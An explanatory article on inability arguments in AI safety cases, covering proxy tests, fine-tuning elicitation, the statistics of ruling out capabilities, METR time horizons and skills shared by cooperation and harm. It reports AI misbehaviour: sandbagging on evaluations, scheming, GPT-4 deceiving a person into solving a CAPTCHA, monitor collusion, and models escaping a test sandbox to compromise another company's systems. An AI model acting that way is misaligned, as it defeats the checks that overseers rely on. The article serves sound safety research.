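# Whether inability arguments in AI safety cases survive overlap between cooperative and adversarial skills

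## What is an inability argument?

An inability argument is an argument that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe because it could not cause a given serious harm even if it, or the person using it, tried. Such harms include a biological weapon built with the system's help, a cyberattack on national infrastructure, and sabotage inside the company that runs the system. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, have relied on this argument when deciding whether to release a model, and they usually support it with tests that the model fails. The argument is normally part of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting.

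### Safety cases

Safety cases come from industries in which a failure can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, safety had meant compliance with design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because the rules gave companies little reason to ask whether a plant as a whole was safe. One was the 1988 disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, which killed 167 people. The regulations that followed Lord Cullen's inquiry require offshore operators to produce a safety case, according to *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992), by the head of the government's offshore safety division.

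In practice, this moves the burden of proof to the operator, who has to argue that the plant is safe. Everyone else may presume it unsafe until the argument convinces them. British nuclear licences work this way today. The licensee must produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and inspectors then look for a clear trail "from safety claims through arguments to evidence" (*The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's 2022 guide for its inspectors).

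*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something, such as "this model cannot carry out that attack". Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim. Engineers often draw a safety case as a chart. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common format, the main goal is at the top, the smaller goals that together imply it are below, and references to data or results are at the bottom.

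Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case of this kind for a chatbot open to anyone with a free account. The objective is to keep the chance of the system causing an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model stays short of a list of red lines, each marking a capability that could enable such an event. The evidence includes expert consultation on where the lines should lie, test results, and reports from outsiders who attacked the system. The scope of the case allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolding (software built around a model to extend what it can do) and a certain amount of further training. Once those allowances run out, the developer must write a new case.

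*Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the cyberattack version in more detail. It divides the total risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a route to harm and a target. It then focuses on the easiest scenarios, on the reasoning that a system that cannot carry out the easy attacks very likely cannot carry out the harder ones.

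Feakins and colleagues, writing from the older engineering tradition, object that AI developers tend to write the safety case after the model exists, whereas a proper one begins with the design and lasts until decommissioning. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test planes not crashing is only one part of the case. This criticism applies most strongly to inability arguments because, as Lee and colleagues point out, developers discover a model's capabilities after training and do not specify them beforehand. The inability that the case relies on was therefore usually found by testing rather than designed, and the next round of training may remove it.

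### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments available to an AI developer into four types and explains them using reasons a robber might not steal a diamond.

An argument that an AI system is safe can resemble an argument that a diamond is safe from a robber. If the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, the argument is an inability argument, and it holds whether or not anyone guards the diamond. If the robber could steal the diamond but is in jail, it is a control argument. The AI system might manage the harm if left alone, but monitoring or isolation prevents it. If the robber is free and able to steal the diamond but does not, Clymer and colleagues call the argument a trustworthiness argument. For an AI system, this means showing that the system behaves as intended across the situations it will meet. Finally, people may have good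 grounds to believe the head of the security company, who says the diamond is safe. In a deference argument, that trusted expert is another AI system, one with a record of judgement and honesty at least as good as that of human experts.

The authors expected developers to move through these in order as systems became more powerful. Inability and control arguments are closely related, though. A control argument uses the structure of an inability argument to show that the system cannot get past the restrictions around it. A pure inability argument has to hold even without those restrictions, such as when the system runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power, or when anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

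### The standard inability argument

Clymer and colleagues give the inability argument a standard form with six premises:

1. A red team, meaning a group of experts who play the attacker, has identified the strategies by which the system or its users could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks: safe test tasks such that a system which fails them could not carry out those strategies.
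3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after developers fine-tune it to pass them, which means training it further on that kind of task.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at those tasks.
5. The system will go on failing them as it learns, or as people modify it, during the deployment window (the period that the case covers).
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with the users and AI systems whose efforts it is meant to anticipate.

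Evaluators use proxy tasks because they cannot responsibly ask a model to build a real weapon. In one of the paper's examples, the harmful strategy is for a system to make money and copy itself across the internet until it has acquired destructive power. The proxy task is to set up an account on an online marketplace for small jobs without help. If the strategy requires the ability to do this task, a system that fails the task cannot carry out the strategy. Passing does not show that the system can carry it out, since a system that can open an account is still a long way from supporting itself. Failing a proxy task that tests an ability the strategy does not require proves nothing about the harm.

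The premises about fine-tuning address an asymmetry in the evidence. A developer can show that a model has an ability by getting it to succeed, but failure is harder to interpret. A model may do badly because it wasn't given the right prompt, and a more advanced model may do badly on purpose (sandbagging). *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* has two useful terms for this.

In that 2025 framework, competence means having a capability and performance means successfully showing it. A failed test is a failure of performance, but the inability argument requires a lack of competence.

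Fine-tuning is meant to close that gap. Members of the red team perform the proxy tasks themselves, and developers train the model on the recordings. If the model still cannot do the tasks, it most likely lacks the ability. Clymer and colleagues treat this training on human demonstrations as the best method available. They give less weight to failure after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successes it happens to find but does little to make it search for them intelligently. They also list ways their preferred method could mislead. The model might be able to do the task in a way the demonstrations didn't show. The training might fail for technical reasons, or use too few examples or too narrow a range. A sufficiently advanced system might even resist the training. In 2024 they judged that researchers did not yet understand well when fine-tuning reliably reveals an ability.

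Even a sound test shows only what the model can do on the day of the test. A system that keeps learning could gain abilities it lacked. The paper describes a hypothetical system that trains on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infers steps it had missed. People can also add abilities deliberately, and if the weights are public, nobody can stop them. Developers can keep testing after release, which helps only if they can still withdraw the model, or they can forecast its abilities, for instance from the relation between training compute and performance.

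Clymer and colleagues consider the premise about the red team hard to justify, because no team will think of everything. Better scaffolding has repeatedly raised what existing models can do, and a red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding for a given task before the rest of the world does. The system itself might also devise a plan that its testers never considered. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask for a team that is competitive with the likely attackers, rather than a complete list of strategies. They also ask for a margin of safety, meaning evidence that the system fails much easier versions of the dangerous task as well. GPT-2, an early language model, has such a margin, since clever scaffolding clearly would not make it capable of causing a catastrophe. The same six premises provide much less assurance about a system that narrowly fails its tests.

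### Capability and propensity

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. For example, locksmiths can open almost any front door, which is a capability, but almost all of them do so only when asked, which is a propensity.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. For capability they take a standard model from psychological testing:

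P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how steeply the chance of success rises as θ passes b. The chance is one half when θ equals b, and more ability never lowers it.

With propensities, by contrast, a system can have too much or too little. Suppose the choice is between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of $500. The even chance has the best average payoff, at $15, but a very timid chooser and a reckless one will both miss it. The paper therefore multiplies a rising curve by a falling one and rescales the result, so that success is likely only inside an ideal band. In its experiments, six families of language models were pushed towards and away from traits such as risk aversion. Capability and propensity together predicted the models' performance better than either did alone.

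An inability argument relies only on the capability curve, with θ far below b for the harmful task, and requires no assumption about what the system tends to do. The gap has to be large because, with a set to 1, a system whose ability is three units below the difficulty still succeeds about one time in twenty, which is far too often if the task is catastrophic. Trustworthiness arguments concern propensity, so they have to establish that a tendency observed in testing will persist in untested situations.

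### Scheming inability and harm inability

The distinction also organises the best-known treatment of one particular danger. Scheming, as Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, use the word, means that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They break the risk into three factors:

P(scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(causes an unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

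The vertical bar means "given that". Because the factors multiply, a developer can show that the whole risk is small by showing that any one factor is close to zero. If the factors were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01, for example, the risk would be 0.001, mostly because the last factor is so small. Balesni and colleagues warn that actual estimates made with current methods would very likely be miscalibrated, so the formula is more useful for showing which factor each argument addresses.

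Scheming inability lowers the first factor, P(can scheme). It means that the system cannot work out that someone with opposing goals oversees it, and then form and carry out a plan in response. Google DeepMind has published such a case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the reasoning: severe harm would require both situational awareness (a grasp of what the system is and where it is running) and stealth skills equal to those of the best humans, and the model lacks at least one of the two. This is an indirect inability argument because it relies on a missing component skill rather than on failure at the harmful task itself.

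Harm inability lowers the last factor, P(causes an unacceptable outcome | will scheme). The developer assumes for the sake of argument that the system schemes, and claims that it is too weak to do serious damage even if nobody tries to stop it. Tests for this cover abilities such as sabotage, cyberattack and persuading powerful people to take extreme actions. The claim can be absolute or limited to a particular setting. Balesni and colleagues note that a model with superhuman persuasion skills could not use them if its only job was to sort items into categories and it could not write anything else. Control measures lower the same factor by other means.

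The middle factor, P(will scheme | can scheme), measures propensity. Balesni and colleagues included it but did not think anyone could yet base a safety case on it.

The last factor in the formula is conditional on the system scheming, which requires that it be able to scheme. Such a system is likely to be more capable in general, so harm inability has to hold for strong models, and a reassuring average over weaker ones does not show that it does. According to the paper, a system that cannot scheme might still do the same sort of harm if a person or another AI system had trained it to carry out a plan it could never have devised. Scheming inability does not rule this out, so the developer needs another argument to do so.

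### Why developers started with inability

In 2024 Balesni and colleagues observed that developers were relying mainly on inability arguments. The most obvious reason is that the arguments seemed true. AISI said that year that existing models lacked the capabilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, and that arguments from capability tests were therefore enough.

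The method was also ready to use. Clymer and colleagues rated tests for dangerous capabilities as strong on both practicality and the confidence they could provide. Developers were already running such tests and publishing the results, so a safety case mostly had to make the implicit reasoning explicit. Buhl and colleagues found no well-established way to support the alternatives (control, trustworthiness and deference arguments), and nobody had tried these under real conditions. An inability argument also does not require a theory of the model's goals, which helps because researchers cannot read those goals from its internals. METR (2025), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, used similar reasoning when it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of the model's limited capabilities.

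Buhl and colleagues thought that early safety cases would probably rely on inability, but that it was unlikely to remain the main focus in the long run. If capabilities kept growing, systems would eventually cross the dangerous thresholds, and developers would have to argue that the systems would not put those capabilities to unacceptable use. Clymer and colleagues rated the scalability of capability tests as weak for a similar reason. They thought a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the dangerous capabilities. AISI expected confidence in the argument to fall gradually as test results approach a threshold, because doubts about the tests, the threshold and possible sandbagging matter more there. It also expected later safety cases to still include some inability claims. For example, a case that relies on safeguards against human misuse still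 has to show that the system is not capable enough to cause the harm intentionally.

Those forecasts concern systems becoming too strong, but which abilities are growing also matters. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case point out that situational awareness, and some of the characteristics that underlie stealth and deception, make an AI product more useful, so the developer will be working to introduce many of the capabilities that could undermine its own safety case. This applies to other models too. An assistant that helps with a negotiation has to judge what the other side believes, and deceiving someone takes the same kind of judgement. An agent that runs a software project has to plan many steps ahead and write code that works, and sabotage also takes planning and code. These are shared skills, used in both helpful and harmful tasks, and customers pay for them. Once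 a system has them to the degree that a harmful task demands, an inability argument can rest only on harm-specific skills, meaning whatever else the task needs. The developer then has to show that such skills exist and that the system lacks them.

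## How do evaluators decide that an ability is absent?

Evaluators have to infer an inability from test results because they can't observe it directly. They start from a harm that worries the developer, work out which abilities it would require, and test the model on tasks that need those abilities. They then combine the results into an overall estimate. If the estimate falls below a set limit, the ability counts as absent in the safety case. Each step adds an assumption, and concluding that a model cannot do a task because it failed every attempt is partly a statistical inference.

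### From a harm to a score

Balesni and colleagues divide the typical dangerous capability evaluation (a test of whether a model can perform tasks that would enable serious harm) into four steps. First, experts model the threat by describing how the harm could come about, and they draw a graph showing which capabilities contribute to which others. Second, evaluators write tasks that measure one or more of these capabilities. Third, they run the model on each task and use the results to estimate the probability that the model can solve it. Fourth, they combine these estimates into a probability for the capability at the top of the graph. Most evaluators do some of this only implicitly, and they rarely draw the graph or put numbers on every task.

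Multiplying a model's scores on separate tasks can understate the danger several times over if the tasks share a skill. Suppose a break-in requires finding a weakness and then exploiting it, and the model, tested on each step separately, manages the first in 10% of runs and the second in 20%. If the two successes are independent, the model does both in 2% of runs. If one underlying skill drives both, so that every run that finds the weakness can also exploit it, the model does both in 10% of runs.

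The limit is usually a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that thresholds can be fairly abstract, which makes it hard to tell when a model has reached one. For example, evaluators can check whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen, but they have to argue that the result predicts how much the model would help an amateur build a bioweapon.

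Evaluators also cannot test constantly, so a model may cross a threshold between two rounds of testing. Developers have responded by testing for milder "precursor" abilities that should appear first. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, doubt that precursors give reliable warning. A precursor may appear only shortly before the dangerous ability, or a third factor, such as training that improves general planning, may produce both at once.

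### What the tasks have to be like

Balesni and colleagues list conditions that must hold for a low score to mean inability. The capability graph must include every ability that could let the system cause the harm in the given setting, and the task suite must cover every capability in the graph. The tasks must be realistic enough for performance on them to predict performance in use. Testers must also have drawn out the model's best performance, a condition that raises problems of its own.

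Researchers have no agreed procedure for showing that a graph is complete. Consulting a wider range of experts helps, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that models learn very differently from humans. For instance, a language model also trained on genomic data might spot a biological threat that no human examiner would have listed.

Testing every capability takes a lot of resources, so Balesni and colleagues allow evaluators to leave out some tests if the evaluators are confident that a model that does badly on the existing tests would also do badly on the missing ones. This confidence is hard to justify, because ability on one task often does not carry over to a related task in any simple way. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study the general mathematical problem of when a subset of tests can support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks.

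Relevance gets harder to ensure as models improve, because the harms in question then involve long projects, large computer systems and other people. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose checking it by experiment. Researchers would describe tasks along a common set of dimensions and accept a safe task as a proxy only if scores on it predict scores on similar tasks. The paper gives an R² above 0.25 as an example of a sufficient standard, meaning that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in the other scores. A proxy could meet that standard and leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained, which is a lot when the conclusion is that a catastrophe cannot happen.

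### A worked example from cybersecurity

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) cover the whole procedure in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which AISI announced that year. They arrange the template as a tree of claims with evidence at the bottom. The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They state this claim in words rather than as a numerical limit because they think a number would suggest more rigour than current methods can supply.

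The tree first separates novel attacks from conventional ones. Evaluators cannot write tests for attacks that nobody has imagined, so the developer promises to monitor the system after release, revise the safety case if a new attack turns up, and take the model offline in an emergency. Conventional attacks go into scenarios, which the template calls risk models. In one of the easiest, a person with technical skills but no security expertise uses the system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The safety case claims that the system cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

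The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. They suit the purpose because a computer can check whether the solver produced the string. One suite tests finding vulnerabilities and another tests exploiting them. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search to help them. They then test the model alone, with some human guidance, or as a tool used by human participants. The results can settle the claim at the bottom of the tree, for example that the system did not beat the apprentice baseline on the suite for finding vulnerabilities.

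Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

| Claim | Defeater | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| The developer will catch novel attacks | Harm may come faster than monitoring can detect it, especially from openly released models | Left to a full safety case |
| The developer will act on what it finds | It has strong incentives not to withdraw a product | Left to a full safety case |
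| The risk models are the right ones | Governments may keep attack methods secret | Work with national cybersecurity authorities |
| The proxy tasks are adequate | Evaluators may favour tasks that the model does badly on | Outside validation or a common task standard |
| The scores reflect real-world ability | Skills may interact, so combined scores may miss part of what the model can do | Outside validation or a common task standard |
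| The testers drew out the model's best performance | Attackers may have better techniques or better training data | More conservative thresholds |
| The model did not underperform on purpose | A sudden jump in ability could let it get past fine-tuning | Track how abilities grow across a model family |

Starting with the easiest risk models also assumes that what is hard for people is hard for AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes AI capabilities as uneven, or "jagged", relative to human ones. An AI might therefore fail a beginner's exercise but succeed at an attack that a human expert would rank as harder.

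The template also has a timing problem, because it concerns the decision to deploy, and models can cause harm before then. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts an incident, disclosed by OpenAI in July 2026, in which models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. Monitoring after release could not have prevented the breach.

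### How many failures are enough?

Suppose the tasks are sound and the model fails every run. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, treats the conclusion that the ability is absent as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester chooses a success rate p that would be unacceptable, assumes the model's true rate is at least that high, and calculates how unlikely the observed failures would then be.

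A model that succeeds at rate p fails a single run with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, it fails n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, and a model with a higher success rate is even less likely to do so. The tester can therefore reject every rate of p or more, at level a, when

(1 − p)^n ≤ a, or equivalently n ≥ ln a / ln(1 − p).

Here a is the highest acceptable chance of clearing a model whose rate is really p or more. For 99% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a is 0.01 and p is 0.001. The formula gives 4,602.9, so the tester needs 4,603 failed runs on each task without one success. The number grows roughly tenfold each time the rate falls by a factor of ten:

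| Success rate to rule out | Failed runs for 95% confidence | Failed runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If one run succeeds, the tester would need about 6,600 runs in total to reach the same conclusion. The test can also fail acceptable models. A model whose true success rate is 0.05%, half the limit, would get through 4,603 runs without a success only about one time in ten.

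Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer a sequential version in which the tester checks the evidence as it comes in and stops when it is strong enough. When the ability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer runs on average than a comparable fixed-length test. The example still needs at least 4,603 runs, because the formula applies to any unbroken series of failures, whenever the tester stops. Testing several abilities raises this minimum, since each test is another chance to clear a model wrongly. With ten abilities and the simplest correction, which divides a by ten, each ability would need 6,905 failed runs.

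Published evaluations are often far smaller. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited negative findings had too little statistical power for the thresholds their policy claims implied. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 items. Most tested for harmful outputs, to which the same arithmetic applies. If a model's true rate of harmful output is 0.1%, a suite of 520 prompts will detect no harmful output 59% of the time, and a suite of 2,100 will detect none 12% of the time.

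Even 0.1% may be too high a limit. At that success rate, someone who can run a model a thousand times, and can tell when it has succeeded, has a 63% chance of at least one success. The limit therefore has to depend on how many attempts an attacker could make, and automated attempts are easy to repeat.

Such numbers are unmanageable with human participants. Each run is one person working with the model, perhaps for days, so 4,603 failures would take 4,603 people per task. Vaccaro and colleagues note that large studies of this kind can already take months, and they judge existing ones too small. Such studies also differ in measuring how much better people do with the model than without it, so they need a comparison group. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest improvement that would matter for safety. They also want researchers to show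 that any effect lies within bounds fixed beforehand, instead of reporting "no significant difference", which a small study may well find even when the model helps a lot.

The formula is misleading if the runs are correlated, as runs of the same model often are. METR tested an agent built on GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A tester who ran thousands more attempts at one of the always-failed tasks would confirm that the model fails that task, but would learn very little about a different task that needs the same ability.

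Variations on one task raise a similar problem because their results can be correlated. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 4,603 runs count as about 1,350 independent ones and confidence drops from 99% to roughly 74%. Kaur presents this correction as an approximation. In the worst case, a single cause, such as a badly chosen prompt or a model that is holding back, makes every run fail, and the number of runs provides almost no evidence that the ability is absent.

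Kaur proposes using fewer, better tests. Suppose a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90% of models that have the ability and appear to succeed against 10% of those that don't. One failed campaign would then cut the odds that the model has the ability by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts designed to distinguish a 0.1% rate from a 0.05% rate would need about 4,400 clean results to cut the odds as much. These percentages are illustrative. To get real figures, a developer would have to run the same campaign against a model known to have the ability, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports such a figure.

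### When models start passing

These methods all depend on observing failures, and the strongest models now fail less often. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes how companies respond by moving on to harder tests, since passing a proxy task does not prove that a model is dangerous. When the best models pass most of a test suite, the suite is saturated and can no longer show how much further their ability extends.

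METR's time horizon illustrates the effect. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete software tasks and fits a curve to a model's success rate as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original figures mostly took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* attributes the width of that interval to a nearly saturated task suite, which had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

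An inability argument depends on the upper end of the interval. If a developer's limit were a 40-hour task, the data behind a 12-hour estimate would not rule out a model well beyond that limit. The 50% success threshold is also too lenient for this purpose, since a model can still complete longer tasks some of the time, and an attacker may need only one success.

The human timings add more uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a timing error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly change how long they take to double. That is more reassuring for forecasters than for a safety case, which has to place a model above or below a fixed level. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that models find tasks that take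 people thirty minutes barely harder than tasks that take two, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Clymer and colleagues require a large margin of safety, but a tenfold margin in human working time could represent a big difference in ability or a small one.

Evaluators can build harder tests. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) recommends dividing effort between tests of the most severe abilities and tests close to what the best models can currently do, so that evaluators soon notice if they have missed a threshold. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its test suite in November 2026. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

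A computer cannot score many of the tasks that models still fail. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. This is good evidence of a present weakness, and of a kind that capture-the-flag exercises cannot provide. But expert grading is slow, so nobody will collect thousands of such failures, and the result depends on what a particular group of experts finds useful. Understanding AI predicts a growing gap between the capabilities that people can measure and those they care about, partly because long projects are hard to judge even when humans do them.

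Evaluators rely even more on judgement when they assess a whole company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot reproduce the reasoning the way they could recompute a failure rate.

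The pace of progress limits how long a finding of absence stays valid. Newsroom America reports that, on METR's recent trend, the length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a developer whose newest model could manage tasks only an eighth as long as the limit would have a model at the limit in about a year. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favours assessing a company repeatedly over the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release, at least for risks from misalignment (systems pursuing goals that their developers did not intend). Such risks can arise inside the company before a model is released.

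## Which skills serve both cooperation and harm?

Many of the component skills in a capability graph for a harmful project are also used in ordinary work. The fullest list of them comes from research on cooperation. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argue that to reach mutually beneficial arrangements with people and other machines, a machine would have to understand the other parties, communicate with them, make commitments they can believe, and work within institutions such as norms and contracts. They warn that many of these abilities are just as useful for coercion, or getting something from someone through threats or force. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this field, claims more broadly in its teaching page *Back-fire Risks* that essentially any ability to influence what others learn, do or understand can add to safety or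 to danger.

### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour. Street (2024) explains in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* why a chatbot benefits from it. Someone who asks for help with a tax return may want to find an adviser, fill in the form or learn how filing works. A model that infers which one they want can give a better answer, and it can also leave out what they already know.

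Deception relies on the same inferences as cooperation. To plant a false belief, a deceiver has to know what the victim believes and predict what they will conclude from a given remark. Street gives the example of GPT-4, which got a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out) by claiming to have a visual impairment.

A better theory of mind can help someone cooperate or do harm. Street reports that children become more cooperative as their theory of mind develops, but also that ringleader bullies have a better theory of mind than their followers, their victims and the children who defend the victims. In simulated negotiations, agents that reasoned one level deeper about each other ("I think that you think that I think") outscored those that didn't, up to the fifth level. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) reports that GPT-4 outscored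 the average person on tests of such nested reasoning.

Deeper reasoning can prevent cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues use the example of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If the players know that they will play exactly ten rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in the tenth, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Players who can follow only a few of those steps may cooperate for most of the game.

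### Commitments and sanctions

A credible commitment can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. If one player can bind itself to cooperate exactly when the other does, the other gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates.

Now suppose the same player demands a payment of 2 and binds itself to do 5 worth of damage to anyone who refuses. The victim loses less by paying, so it pays. Both commitments work by convincing others that the player will do something it would otherwise have no reason to do. Without them, the player would gain more by defecting once its partner had cooperated, earning 5 instead of 3, and would gain nothing by damaging a victim who had already refused.

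Dafoe and colleagues suggest that some forms of commitment may favour cooperation. A legal contract needs the consent of both sides, so it is poorly suited to making threats. Commitments that an agent can make alone are more worrying. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course material describes a "commitment race", in which each agent has an incentive to bind itself before the others do, without waiting to learn about them.

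Sanctioning means imposing a cost on someone because of what they did. For example, users of a file-sharing network may refuse to share with people who never share. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that norms cannot function among agents that are unable to sanction. To sanction, an agent has to notice the behaviour, trace it to the right party and be able to make that party worse off. An extortionist needs the same abilities. Sanctioning and extortion differ in whose interests the rule serves, and even open coercion can be benign, as when a parent stops a child from running into the road.

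### Shaping, teaching and persuasion

In opponent shaping, one agent influences what another learns by changing the experiences it learns from. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player might answer every defection with a defection until its partner learns to cooperate. With the same understanding of how the partner learns, it could instead punish every refusal of a lopsided deal until the partner learns to give in. Either way, the agent has to predict how the learner will change, and it gets little feedback until that change happens. Dafoe and colleagues describe the same difficulty in training machines to teach, where nobody can judge the teaching until the student has learned.

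Teaching and manipulation both involve choosing what to say, in what order and with what emphasis, but teaching aims to give the listener a true belief, while manipulation aims to produce one that suits the speaker. Street expects users to have trouble telling the two apart, because manipulation may consist of leaving something out. Harm can also occur without anyone intending it. A model that is good at predicting reactions may learn to give pleasing answers, and a voter who wants to choose the best candidate for the community may still prefer answers that don't challenge existing biases.

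### Finding and using software faults

Maintainers and attackers both look for places where a program does something its author did not expect. Suppose a program accepts input longer than the space set aside for it. A maintainer and an attacker do the same work to find this fault, after which the maintainer adds a length check and the attacker sends input that overruns the space.

Once a vulnerability has been found, repairing it and exploiting it are different tasks. A repair has to leave the rest of the program working, and an attack may have to get past other defences. Goemans and colleagues test discovery and exploitation separately. Inserting a fault on purpose also draws on ordinary skills. The saboteur has to write code that otherwise works and know which mistakes a reviewer is likely to miss. Experienced reviewers also know which mistakes those are.

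### Collusion

Sometimes the cooperation is itself the harm. Two sellers who agree to keep prices high have to understand each other, communicate and keep their word, and their customers pay more as a result. Students who share answers in an exam also cooperate. People call such cooperation collusion when outsiders have reason to oppose it, usually because they were relying on the parties to compete or act independently.

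The Cooperative AI Foundation says there is no clear-cut technical distinction between collusion and other cooperation. A test that covers only the cooperating agents will therefore miss collusion, because the difference lies in how it affects everyone else. Dafoe and colleagues cite research suggesting that pricing algorithms could make collusion between firms more likely even without explicit communication. Collusion is especially a problem for any safety case in which one AI system monitors another, because the monitor is useless if the two collude.

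Dafoe and colleagues still expect large, widespread gains in cooperative skill to do more good than harm. One of their reasons is that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. This argument requires both sides to improve, but Street worries about people who have no comparable assistant, and a developer's safety case must also cover them.

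### Three relations between helpful and harmful skill

Evaluators need to know how a helpful skill and a harmful one are connected, because the connection determines what a system with the helpful skill could still lack.

A cooperative skill and a harmful one may be the same skill used for different aims. A system that can find a software fault for the maintainer can also find it for an attacker, so no test of ability will separate the two uses. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, asks for measures that distinguish desirable from undesirable uses of a capability. For a skill like this, such a measure would have to examine the system's propensity.

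A harmful task may require some skills that cooperation also uses and others specific to harm. A liar needs theory of mind, but also has to hold back the truth and keep the story consistent. A system could be excellent at theory of mind and poor at the other two.

The two skills may also be separate but rise together because models improve in general. A new model may write better customer emails and also know more chemistry, although neither ability depends on the other. Test scores would rise together in all three cases, so a correlation cannot show which one applies. Training one skill by itself and checking whether the other changes can tell us more.

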